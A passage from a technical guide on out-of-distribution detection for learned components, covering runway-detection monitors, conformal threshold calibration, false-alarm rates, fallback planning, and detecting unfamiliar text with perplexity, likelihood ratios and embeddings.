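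This problem goes away if every unfamiliar input is more than τ from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a training image, and with enough images the accepted region covers nearly all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and either density is sufficiently smooth. A designer who relies on these results has to justify the assumptions for the actual inputs. For example, an image of a closed runway may be very close to an image of an open one under any distance that treats all parts of the image equally.

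Jaziri and colleagues describe an earlier proof that, for most scores a single-score monitor could use, some departure from the training data produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. The monitor flags that departure only as often as it raises false alarms on normal inputs. For example, turning every runway image upside down leaves its brightness, saturation, entropy and edge share practically unchanged, so a monitor that uses only those four measures cannot detect an inverted camera.

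### Where detectors do work

The impossibility results concern guarantees over broad sets of possible departures. A detector can still work well on a departure that engineers can name and test, such as tape over a lens. The results also depend on the features, and features from broad training often keep differences that a narrow classifier discards.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted a small detector to DINOv3 features of photographs from 100 familiar classes, without retraining DINOv3 or using the class labels. The detector distinguished these photographs from similar ones in ten other classes with an AUROC of 0.943, close to earlier results from networks retrained with labels. With the larger models, a plain Mahalanobis distance did about as well as their more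 elaborate detector.

This is good evidence that not every set of features leads to the dog failure. But, as with CLIP, the broad model's training data may include the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues found that models did much better on ImageNet-OOD when their earlier training had included the larger ImageNet collection, which is the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Broad training may not help in the same way with detecting a runway defect that rarely appears in published photographs.

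Retraining a broad model can also remove some of its advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four sets of unfamiliar images. Engineers who adapt a broad model to find runways could keep an unmodified copy for the monitor.

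Detectors miss far more unfamiliar inputs when those inputs resemble the training data. Researchers call inputs far OOD when they differ obviously from that data and near OOD when they are similar to it, such as a new breed of dog for a classifier of dog breeds. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) examines models trained on a single kind of image, as a runway network is. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, one detector missed an average of 1.09% of images from other domains and 81.21% of images of new classes from the same domain across eight benchmarks. The paper calls the problem of detecting such new classes "largely unsolved".

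Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that even current models are poor at detecting unfamiliar images that closely resemble familiar ones. They collected 655 photographs that ImageNet's creators had mistakenly assigned to one of its 1,000 classes. More than half show a close relative of the assigned class, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument. At the same kind of threshold, every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of the photographs, and the best combination based on a classifier trained for ImageNet missed 64.4%. These images had already misled human labellers, so they are harder to detect than most unfamiliar inputs a monitor will meet. Still, detectors may also miss objects that differ from familiar ones only in a small detail, such as a closed runway.

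### A test plan before deployment

Engineers can check for each of these failures separately. For the runway monitor, the tests could be as follows.

| Possible failure | Test | Result that calls for a change |
|---|---|---|
| The features don't distinguish a new object | Train a linear classifier to separate open from closed runways using the monitor's features, then test it at other airports | A low AUROC: add other features or another source of information |
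| Irrelevant features hide the difference | Compare the monitor's AUROC on the same test images with the linear classifier's | A large gap: build a recogniser for that departure |
| Ambiguous familiar views look new | Measure the false alarm rate separately for parallel runways, dusk and worn markings | A much higher rate in one permitted condition |
| New content gets a confident answer | Collect taxiways and straight roads on which the network draws a confident box | The monitor accepts many of them |
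| Simple images look normal | Test blank cloud, a covered lens and plain grey images | Scores within or beyond the familiar end of the usual range |
| Example outliers don't represent later ones | Test kinds of departure that the developers never saw, both near and far | A sharp fall from the detection rate on known kinds |
| Outlier exposure weakens the component | Measure the runway network's accuracy in light haze before and after it | More errors in permitted conditions |

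The linear classifier in the first two tests is a diagnostic tool and does not need to be part of the aircraft system. The team should train it on some airports and test it on others, or it may learn to recognise the airports instead of the crosses.

Engineers should keep results for near and far departures separate. Averaging the two miss rates in *Beyond the Class Subspace* would give about 41%, which describes neither case. Each kind of departure also needs enough test examples. If a monitor catches all 20 independent images of one kind, engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that its detection rate for that kind is above about 86%, since 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

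The test labels need checking too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark that wrongly included a class from the training data among its unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Familiar test sets can also contain unfamiliar images, so that a correct alarm counts as a false one. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two trained annotators judge each suspect image independently, and a third joined them to resolve disagreements. They excluded 980 of 2,597 images because the annotators could not agree on a label. A runway team could use the same procedure but should keep the ambiguous images as a separate test, because the aircraft will still encounter such views.

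The team should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the component, even if the new version finds runways more accurately. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the same type of network. As classification accuracy rose, average detection performance first improved and then declined, and the effect of each training method varied between detectors.

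## Setting the threshold and responding to an alarm

A detector that passes these tests gives every image a score, but the designer still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm and decide what the aircraft does next. Hodge and colleagues advise stating the requirement as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, because developers cannot aim for "a robust OOD detector". The false alarm rate is easier to control than the detection rate because designers need only ordinary data to set it.

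### Calibrating on held-out images

The designer starts with n in-distribution images that nobody used to train the component or the detector, and computes a score for each. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes a standard way to turn these scores into a threshold. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at rank

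k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. A new in-distribution image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten. Its chance of causing a false alarm is therefore 1%.

This reasoning assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The distribution can have any shape, and the detector can be of any quality.

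A conformal p-value expresses the same calculation as a number for each input. In the form that Bates, Candès and colleagues use in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), adapted to scores that are high for unusual inputs, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If four of the 999 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, its p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. For an in-distribution input, the probability that p is at most α is at most α, so a monitor that raises an alarm when p ≤ 0.01 has a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1). With 50 images it is about 0.02, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 would never raise an alarm.

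The 1% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. Suppose the set has 99 images and the threshold is their highest score. The true false alarm rate exceeds 3% if all 99 come from the lowest-scoring 97% of ordinary images, which happens for about 5% of calibration sets (0.97^99 ≈ 0.05). Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but sometimes detect fewer outliers. For a single threshold, using the highest score among 299 images keeps the true rate at or below 1% for about 95% of calibration sets, because 0.99^299 ≈ 0.05.

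These calculations assume that the images are independent. Dario and colleagues put all pictures of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because pictures of one runway are very similar. Their validation set had 1,458 images but only five runways, so for calibration it would be equivalent to far fewer than 1,458 independent images.

The limits for the image statistics came from the training images, and the paper gives 1% as an example of the cutoff for each of four properties. If each property ruled out 1% of the training images, the monitor would reject at most 4% of them, but it rejected 19.1% of the unaltered test images. Several factors could have contributed to this. All the test runways were new, some views were outside the landing cone, and the fitted curves may have matched the data poorly. Calibrating on held-out runways would probably have exposed much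 of the excess.

Running several detectors also raises the total false alarm rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets three detectors to a 5% false alarm rate each and notes that this gives no joint guarantee. If the system rejects an input whenever any one of them raises an alarm, the total rate could be as high as 15%. Setting each detector to about 1.67% would keep the total within 5%.

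None of this limits the number of misses, because the calculation uses no OOD images. A detector that gave every image a random score would meet the 1% guarantee but flag only 1% of foggy images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often leaves a test with low statistical power.

### How many alarms are real

The chance that an image is ordinary depends on how common departures are, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean that this chance is 0.5%. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of departures, has a 5% false alarm rate, and encounters one departure per 1,000 inputs. In 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 departures and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

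In general, if π is the share of departures, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Perfect detection would barely change the share of alarms that correspond to real departures, leaving it at about 2%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. When departures are rare, a designer who wants believable alarms should therefore reduce the false alarm rate first.

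Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues make a related suggestion in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). They monitor robots whose networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They want operators to have a bound on the probability that a flagged run will fail, as well as the monitor's error rates. A pilot who learns from experience that about 53 in 54 alarms are false may well stop reacting to them.

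### From single frames to whole landings

An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second takes about 77 seconds to pass through the landing cone, so a landing aid whose camera takes eight pictures a second examines roughly 600 images per approach. If each image has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the average landing would have six false alarms, and only about 0.2% of landings (0.99^600) would have none. Limiting false alarms to one landing in a hundred would require a rate of about 0.0017% per image, and calibrating for that rate would take about 60,000 independent images.

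Successive frames are not independent, because they share the same runway, light and lens. In the extreme case, the monitor classifies every frame of a landing the same way. A false alarm rate of 1% per frame then means that 1% of landings have a false alarm, which lasts the whole landing. Two monitors with the same rate per frame can therefore differ greatly in how many landings have a false alarm and how long it lasts.

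Designers can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. For a two-armed robot, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the scores over 50 samples, giving the latest the most weight, and sets the threshold from the highest smoothed score in each normal run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. For a landing aid, 99 recorded landings would be enough to set an average rate of one false alarm per 100 landings, even if the frames within a landing depend strongly on one another.

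The threshold can also change during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), for example, allows different scores at different stages of a robot's task. According to the paper, its guarantee is only approximate on tasks absent from the calibration runs. A guarantee calibrated on landings would be in doubt for the same reason at airports missing from those landings, or with a worn or ageing camera.

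Besides smoothing, another form of temporal filtering is to wait for several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, requiring three consecutive alarms would reduce the share of landings with a false alarm from 99.8% to about 0.06%. If instead each alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 600 frames contain about three separate bursts of alarms, and a quarter of those last at least three frames. About half of all landings would still have a false alarm, so a designer who assumes independence would badly overestimate the filter's benefit.

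Waiting for the third frame also delays the alarm by a quarter of a second, during which the aircraft travels about 18 metres. The delay may be acceptable for fog or a dirty lens, which persist, but a burst of glare lasting two frames would never trigger the alarm.

### What the runway monitors gained and cost

False alarm and detection rates describe how a monitor handles unusual inputs, but the system's safety depends on the component's errors. Dario and colleagues use three measures for this, each a share of all images:

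- safety gain: the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its output
- residual hazard: the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its output
- availability cost: the component is right and the monitor rejects its output.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the component's error rate. If a monitor rejects everything, the residual hazard is zero, but the availability cost equals the component's success rate.

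The runway network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. This is stricter than the common limit of 50%.

The monitors were the rule on the landing cone, the four image statistics and the box monitor. The table gives the results, in per cent, on unaltered images. The last column is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted, calculated from the other figures.

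| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Rule | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Box monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Rule + image statistics | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Rule + box monitor | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Image statistics + box monitor | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
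| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 20.2% to 10.5%. They rejected 40.8% of all images, including 31.1% that the network had handled correctly, which amounts to 39% of its correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 12.0%, so most of the reduction came from using the network less. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted.

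About 21% of the images that the image statistics rejected were errors, compared with 20.2% of all images, so the statistics did little better than chance at finding errors. Of the images that the box monitor rejected, 38% were errors.

The combined gain nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but it is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images independently and at random would show much the same pattern.

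Whether the exchange is worthwhile again depends on k, the harm from accepting an error relative to the harm from needlessly rejecting a correct output. A monitor is better than none if k times its safety gain exceeds its loss of availability. For all three monitors together, k must be above about 3.2. But if k is above about 4.6, it would be better still to reject every image and never use the network. For a landing, k is surely higher than that, so on these figures the network would not be worth using even with the monitors. The paper also concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

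The second experiment applied five kinds of image damage at three strengths, producing 15 altered copies of the test set. The experiment left out the rule, which could not detect the damage because the position data stayed the same. All figures are percentages of images. The safety gain is the error rate minus the residual hazard.

| Damage and strength | Error rate | Image statistics: residual hazard | Image statistics: availability cost | Box monitor: residual hazard | Box monitor: availability cost | Both: residual hazard | Both: availability cost |
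|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28.1 | 4.3 | 57.2 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 58.9 |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1 | 0.5 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 53.9 |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 31.7 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42.1 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 48.6 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
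| Fog 1 | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 | 12.6 | 35.1 |
| Fog 2 | 26.1 | 6.2 | 58.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 60.2 |
| Fog 3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 67.2 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 46.0 |
| Noise 1 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
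| Noise 2 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Noise 3 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 18.4 |

The image statistics left a residual hazard of zero (to one decimal place) in six of the 15 conditions, but in each of those they rejected at least 99.8% of the images, which amounts to switching the network off. That is sensible under the strongest noise but wasteful under the lightest.

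The image statistics failed mainly on frosted blur. They missed 81% of the network's errors at the lowest blur strength and slightly more at the middle strength. They caught most of the errors (70%) only at the highest strength. A threshold set to give fewer false alarms on ordinary images would have missed at least as many errors.

### How many departures to test

A claim about misses needs examples of departures. The earlier calculation for a monitor that caught all 20 images has a simple general form. If it catches all n independent examples of one kind, solving (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives the upper limit on its miss rate m at 95% confidence, which is approximately

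m ≈ 3/n.

Catching 60 foggy approaches out of 60 therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is below 5%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1% takes about 300 approaches with no misses, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test that allows one miss needs about 470 approaches to support the 1% claim.

The examples have to be independent, and 600 frames from one foggy approach are closer to one trial than to 600. In the medium noise test, the image statistics appear to have caught all of the roughly 1,330 errors, though the reported figures are rounded. Treating the images as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the miss rate, but treating the 79 runways as the independent units raises that bound to 3.8%. The result also applies only to that kind and strength of image damage.

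Designers can also choose the threshold from known failures, so that few of those failures score below it. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this to control the share of fires that an image-based alarm misses. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets a robot's threshold from runs that ended in a spill.

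Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone adapt the idea to moving vehicles in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). From each calibration run they take the score at the first moment the perception error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. Using only one score per run avoids the dependence between frames. With N recorded failures, they prove that

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV,

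where δ is a risk level that the designer sets. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the failures in service differ from those in calibration, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. For an overall limit of 1%, the designer needs more than 99 recorded failures, or the monitor has to raise an alarm all the time. This is fewer than the 300 above because the bound holds on average over calibration sets, not with 95% confidence for one of them. If TV is 0.1, a bound of 1% becomes 11%. Nobody can calculate TV for a departure that nobody has recorded.

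Podolinsky and colleagues' method bounds false alarms and misses jointly, and counts a detection only if it comes before the failure. Both targets held in every test run where the method had certified a threshold, except on tasks absent from calibration, where the false alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs. With baseline methods, it held in at most 21%. The method therefore helps, but calibration on known failures doesn't carry over reliably to new conditions.

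### Responding in time

A correct alarm is useful only if detection, decision and action can all be completed before harm occurs. In a simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a network trained in clear morning weather guided an aircraft along a runway. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 trials.

Handing control to a person is usually the slowest response. Suppose a pilot needs eight seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and take over. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft is about 79 seconds from the runway when it enters the landing cone and about two seconds away when it leaves the cone. The pilot therefore has time to take over during most of the approach, but not once the runway is less than eight seconds away.

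Torens and colleagues recommend warning early enough for the pilot or the backup to respond before the aircraft reaches the limit of its operating domain. For example, if a drone has a ceiling of 50 metres and climbs at 2 metres per second, a pilot who needs eight seconds to respond should get the warning at 34 metres. Their design shows the pilot a warning light, the live image, and the number of images rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. These counts help the pilot distinguish an isolated rejection from a lasting problem. The design gives no early warning of a sudden camera fault.

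The system can also respond to an alarm by restricting its own operation. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tests this on a simulated taxiing aircraft guided by a neural network. Each alarm reduces the aircraft's speed. If the next image looks safe, the network resumes control, and if the alarms continue, the aircraft eventually stops. In two examples, the network alone steered the aircraft off the runway, once after the aircraft came too close to the edge and once after the network misread the markings. Slowing down kept the aircraft safe in both. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, however, and braking on the ground takes time too. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs ten seconds and 50 metres to stop.

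Switching to a simpler, verified function can take a fraction of a second, because no person has to understand the situation first. In the same paper, a backup that took the aircraft's position from satellite navigation greatly reduced the number of starting states that led to failure. The backup must not be affected by whatever has disturbed the network, so a second vision algorithm using the same blurred camera would be a poor choice.

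If a score hovers around the threshold, control could pass between the network and the backup several times a second, which engineers call chattering. A common solution is to make it harder to return to the network than to leave it, for example by switching to the backup after three alarms but switching back only after two seconds without any. Torens and colleagues also ask whether a component should be allowed to resume after an alarm. Frequent false alarms would make it nearly useless if it could not resume, but even if it can, the backup has to be good enough for the time it spends in control. With all three runway monitors, the backup would have to handle about two images in five.

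### When no safe fallback exists

Some standard responses are safe only in certain places. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails. This is safe over a field, but over a busy road it could cause the accident the monitor was meant to prevent. They therefore plan the response before any alarm occurs.

Their method relies on recovery sets, which are groups of states in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely without the failed component. For the drone, one such set is being stationary on suitable ground. At every step, the controller plans both the normal route and an escape route that reaches a recovery set using only the remaining sensors. It takes the next step only if an escape route will still exist afterwards.

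In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it could not safely land. The controller first stayed within reach of the near side, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a route to the far side. A controller that looked for an escape route only after its vision failed came down in the strip. The monitor in these simulations was perfect, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how well the method works with a detector that misses faults.

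The controller also needs a limit on the perception error it will tolerate. A higher limit produces fewer alarms and triggers the fallback less often, but the vehicle must always keep wider margins, which can make its routes less direct.

A fallback can also become unavailable. In the air taxi example of Torens and colleagues, a false report of a person on the landing pad is harmless as long as the aircraft can hover, divert or ask a pilot for help. But hovering uses energy, and the detector may report people on the alternative pads too. Torens and colleagues note that an attacker could cause false detections at many pads at once, so that a response that is safe for one aircraft fails for all of them.

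If the designer cannot find a fallback for part of a journey, the safest choice is to exclude that part from the operating domain, or to let the aircraft enter it only when the component isn't needed. Otherwise the system must sometimes choose between two risks. Suppose the fallback carries some risk whether or not the alarm is real. Using it reduces the expected harm only if

P(error | alarm) × harm from an error > harm from the fallback.

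In the earlier example, where about 2% of alarms are real, an error has to be at least 54 times as harmful as the fallback to justify using the fallback, even if every real departure causes an error. A go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away, probably meets that condition on most approaches. An emergency stop on a busy motorway might not, in which case the component itself has to be reliable enough to continue.

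## Detecting unfamiliar text

Many learned components take text instead of images, such as one that sorts customers' requests for a bank's assistant or one that summarises news articles. Designers can still compute a score for each input and use ordinary examples to set a threshold, but a suitable score is harder to find for text.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Image measures such as edge content can change gradually as fog thickens, but text changes by whole tokens, and a single token can reverse the meaning, as "not" does in "the loan was not approved."

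Text also has no physical parameters such as brightness. A rule can check a message's length or language and reject one that is empty or in Finnish, but these checks can't establish whether a message is about mortgages. The bank therefore has to define the assistant's operating domain as a list of topics or tasks, and checking a request against that list takes some understanding of the request.

### Background shift and semantic shift

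*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which are related to the correct label, and background features, such as genre and style, which are not. For a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic, and "movie" and "book" are background. A change from film reviews to book reviews is therefore mostly a background shift. If someone asks a flight-booking assistant for a meal voucher, that is a semantic shift, because the request belongs to none of the assistant's classes.

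Background shift corresponds closely to covariate shift, since the correct label for a given text stays the same. The two meanings of semantic shift match less well. One of Arora and colleagues' test sets consists of film reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. They count this as semantic shift because the words that express the verdict have changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for changes in the relationship between inputs and correct labels. Anyone would have given the edited text the same label before the shift, so under this definition it is covariate shift. For a safety argument, the important difference is that the classifier could label an edited review correctly, whereas the booking assistant has no correct class for the voucher.

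### Perplexity and confidence

Perplexity indicates how poorly a language model predicts a text. For tokens x₁ to x_T it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. Engineers first fine-tune the model on familiar text, so unfamiliar text should have a higher perplexity. Dividing by T stops long texts from looking unusual merely because they are long.

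The averaging also hides small changes. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 to the four words of "the loan was approved", treating each word as one token. The perplexity is about 4.7. If the sentence becomes "the loan was not approved", with a probability of 0.1 for "not" and 0.4 for "approved", the perplexity rises only to about 4.8, although the meaning is the opposite.

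The other common score is a classifier's confidence in its top label, as with images. This score depends mainly on semantic features, because background features don't help distinguish the classes. Arora and colleagues compared the two scores on 14 pairs of datasets, using GPT-2 (an early language model) for perplexity and RoBERTa (a pretrained text network of similar size) as the classifier. The table shows five of those pairs and the edited reviews.

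| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Type of shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews of another length (IMDB) | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 points |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Sentence pairs, judged for whether one implies the other (SNLI) | Pairs from other sources (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
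| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | No correct label available |
| Four categories of encyclopedia entry | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | No correct label available |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews edited to reverse the verdict | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 | Not given |

Perplexity detected unfamiliar text better than confidence did on 11 of the 12 background pairs, while confidence did better on both semantic pairs. The models are old, but the explanation for this pattern doesn't depend on their age.

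The last column matters more for a monitor. Perplexity separated the unfamiliar business reviews from familiar text almost perfectly, but the classifier was right about 94.4% of those reviews, slightly more than on familiar text. A monitor that rejected them would discard about 17 correct answers for every error it caught. On the sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, so the same kind of monitor would be useful. The two AUROC values, 0.987 and 0.946, don't reflect this difference, so engineers have to test the component as well as the detector, as with images.

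Perplexity can also rate unfamiliar text as more familiar than ordinary text. Arora and colleagues tested sentence pairs with the phrase "and true is true" added five times. The AUROC was 0.196, meaning that the padded text usually looked more familiar than ordinary text, because language models give repeated phrases a high probability. Similarly, some generative image models rated plain house numbers as more likely than the photographs they were trained on. A customer who pastes the same line several times could get an off-topic message past a perplexity monitor.

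### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio corrects for text that is easy or hard to predict whatever its topic. It compares a general language model with a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text:

s(x) = (1/T) × [log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)].

Fine-tuning should make in-scope text much easier to predict but have little effect on how predictable other text is, so a high score suggests unfamiliar text. The formula for the odds that an input is unfamiliar requires p_out, which a single model of the training data cannot supply, so the general model is used as a substitute.

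Suppose an in-scope request contains several rare product names. Its average log probability per token is −6.0 under the base model and −4.0 under the tuned one. A repetitive off-topic message averages −1.0 and −1.2. Perplexity under the tuned model ranks the request as far more unfamiliar (about 55 against 3.3). The log-likelihood ratio, base minus tuned, reverses the order, giving −2.0 for the request and +0.2 for the off-topic message.

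The ratio requires running two language models on every input. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) treat it as the strongest existing method for a designer who has only in-scope examples, and compare their own detector mainly against it.

### Embeddings and internal features

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a token or a whole text. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, so a monitor can score how unfamiliar a text is by the distance of its embedding from those of the training texts. The simplest version averages the embeddings of all tokens in a text, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of that average from the training data.

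Averaging over tokens can discard what distinguishes two texts. *AP-OOD* gives an example in which each text has two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In familiar texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other is near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens are near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate the two groups.

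*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which tokens that point in a chosen direction w count for more. In the example, if w is (1, 1), the familiar tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w, and a weighting that favours the first gives a result near 2. Both unfamiliar tokens have a dot product of 0, so any weighting gives 0. The full method learns many such directions from familiar text, compares each weighted average with the corresponding average for the training texts, and adds up the squared differences. With equal weights and a full set of directions, it reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

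Larger language models provide more internal information. Shaheen and Mendelson applied sparse autoencoders to the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. These networks re-express a model's internal state as a few active features out of about 16,000, many of which match recognisable concepts. For each layer, they kept the ten strongest features and learned from in-scope text which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. They treated a text as unusual if its features followed each other in ways that were rare in the in-scope examples.

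An early version that recorded only which combinations had occurred averaged an AUROC of 0.845 over 12 comparisons using single layers, and 0.916 using pairs of neighbouring layers. The finished detector was competitive with the likelihood ratio on three collections where the familiar and unfamiliar texts had the same style but different subjects. With the smaller model, it did much worse on a collection of 150 finely divided kinds of request. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to separate so many specific requests. Detection failed for a similar reason on the dog that looked like a cat to an image classifier.

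The case for fine-tuning the language model before using it as a detector is less clear. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, summarises experiments on the LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on in-distribution text could improve detection. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on images mostly worsened detection, so a designer should compare the model with and without fine-tuning on the kinds of out-of-distribution input that matter.

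### Summaries and translations

A component that writes text has no fixed list of labels, so a monitor cannot use a classifier's confidence. It can instead examine the input or measure how uncertain the model was about its output. *AP-OOD* describes a failure on unfamiliar text in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN.

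The experiments in *AP-OOD* use a summariser of this kind and four sources of unfamiliar text. Of the three detectors in the table, the first two examine the input and the third uses the perplexity of the summary.

| Unfamiliar text | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, *AP-OOD* | AUROC, perplexity of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.779 |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.826 |
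| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.864 | 0.985 | 0.529 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 | 0.417 |

All three detectors did better on dialogues than on news from other publishers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar articles, the Mahalanobis distance let through 0.2% of the dialogues and 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The new method let through 13% of those articles and averaged 4.7% over the four sources, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. Its results are among the strongest so far on unfamiliar news, and it takes much less time than one run of the summariser's encoder.

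Perplexity did badly because there are many good ways to summarise an article, so a model can be unsure which words to choose without being unsure about the content. Uncertainty about the words is more informative in translation, because a translation has to follow its source sentence closely. In tests of an English-to-French system, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.723, better than most embedding methods applied to the output, while the method from *AP-OOD* reached 0.774.

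Even so, it accepted 70% of the unfamiliar sentences on average. It recognised computing texts well (0.944) but did little better than chance on legal texts (0.574). It scored only 0.645 on one set of news sentences, but that set belongs to the same collection as the training data and may barely differ from it, so the low score is not necessarily a fault. The scores measure only whether the detector recognised where a sentence came from, and a designer would also need to know whether the French was wrong.

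### Requests outside an assistant's scope

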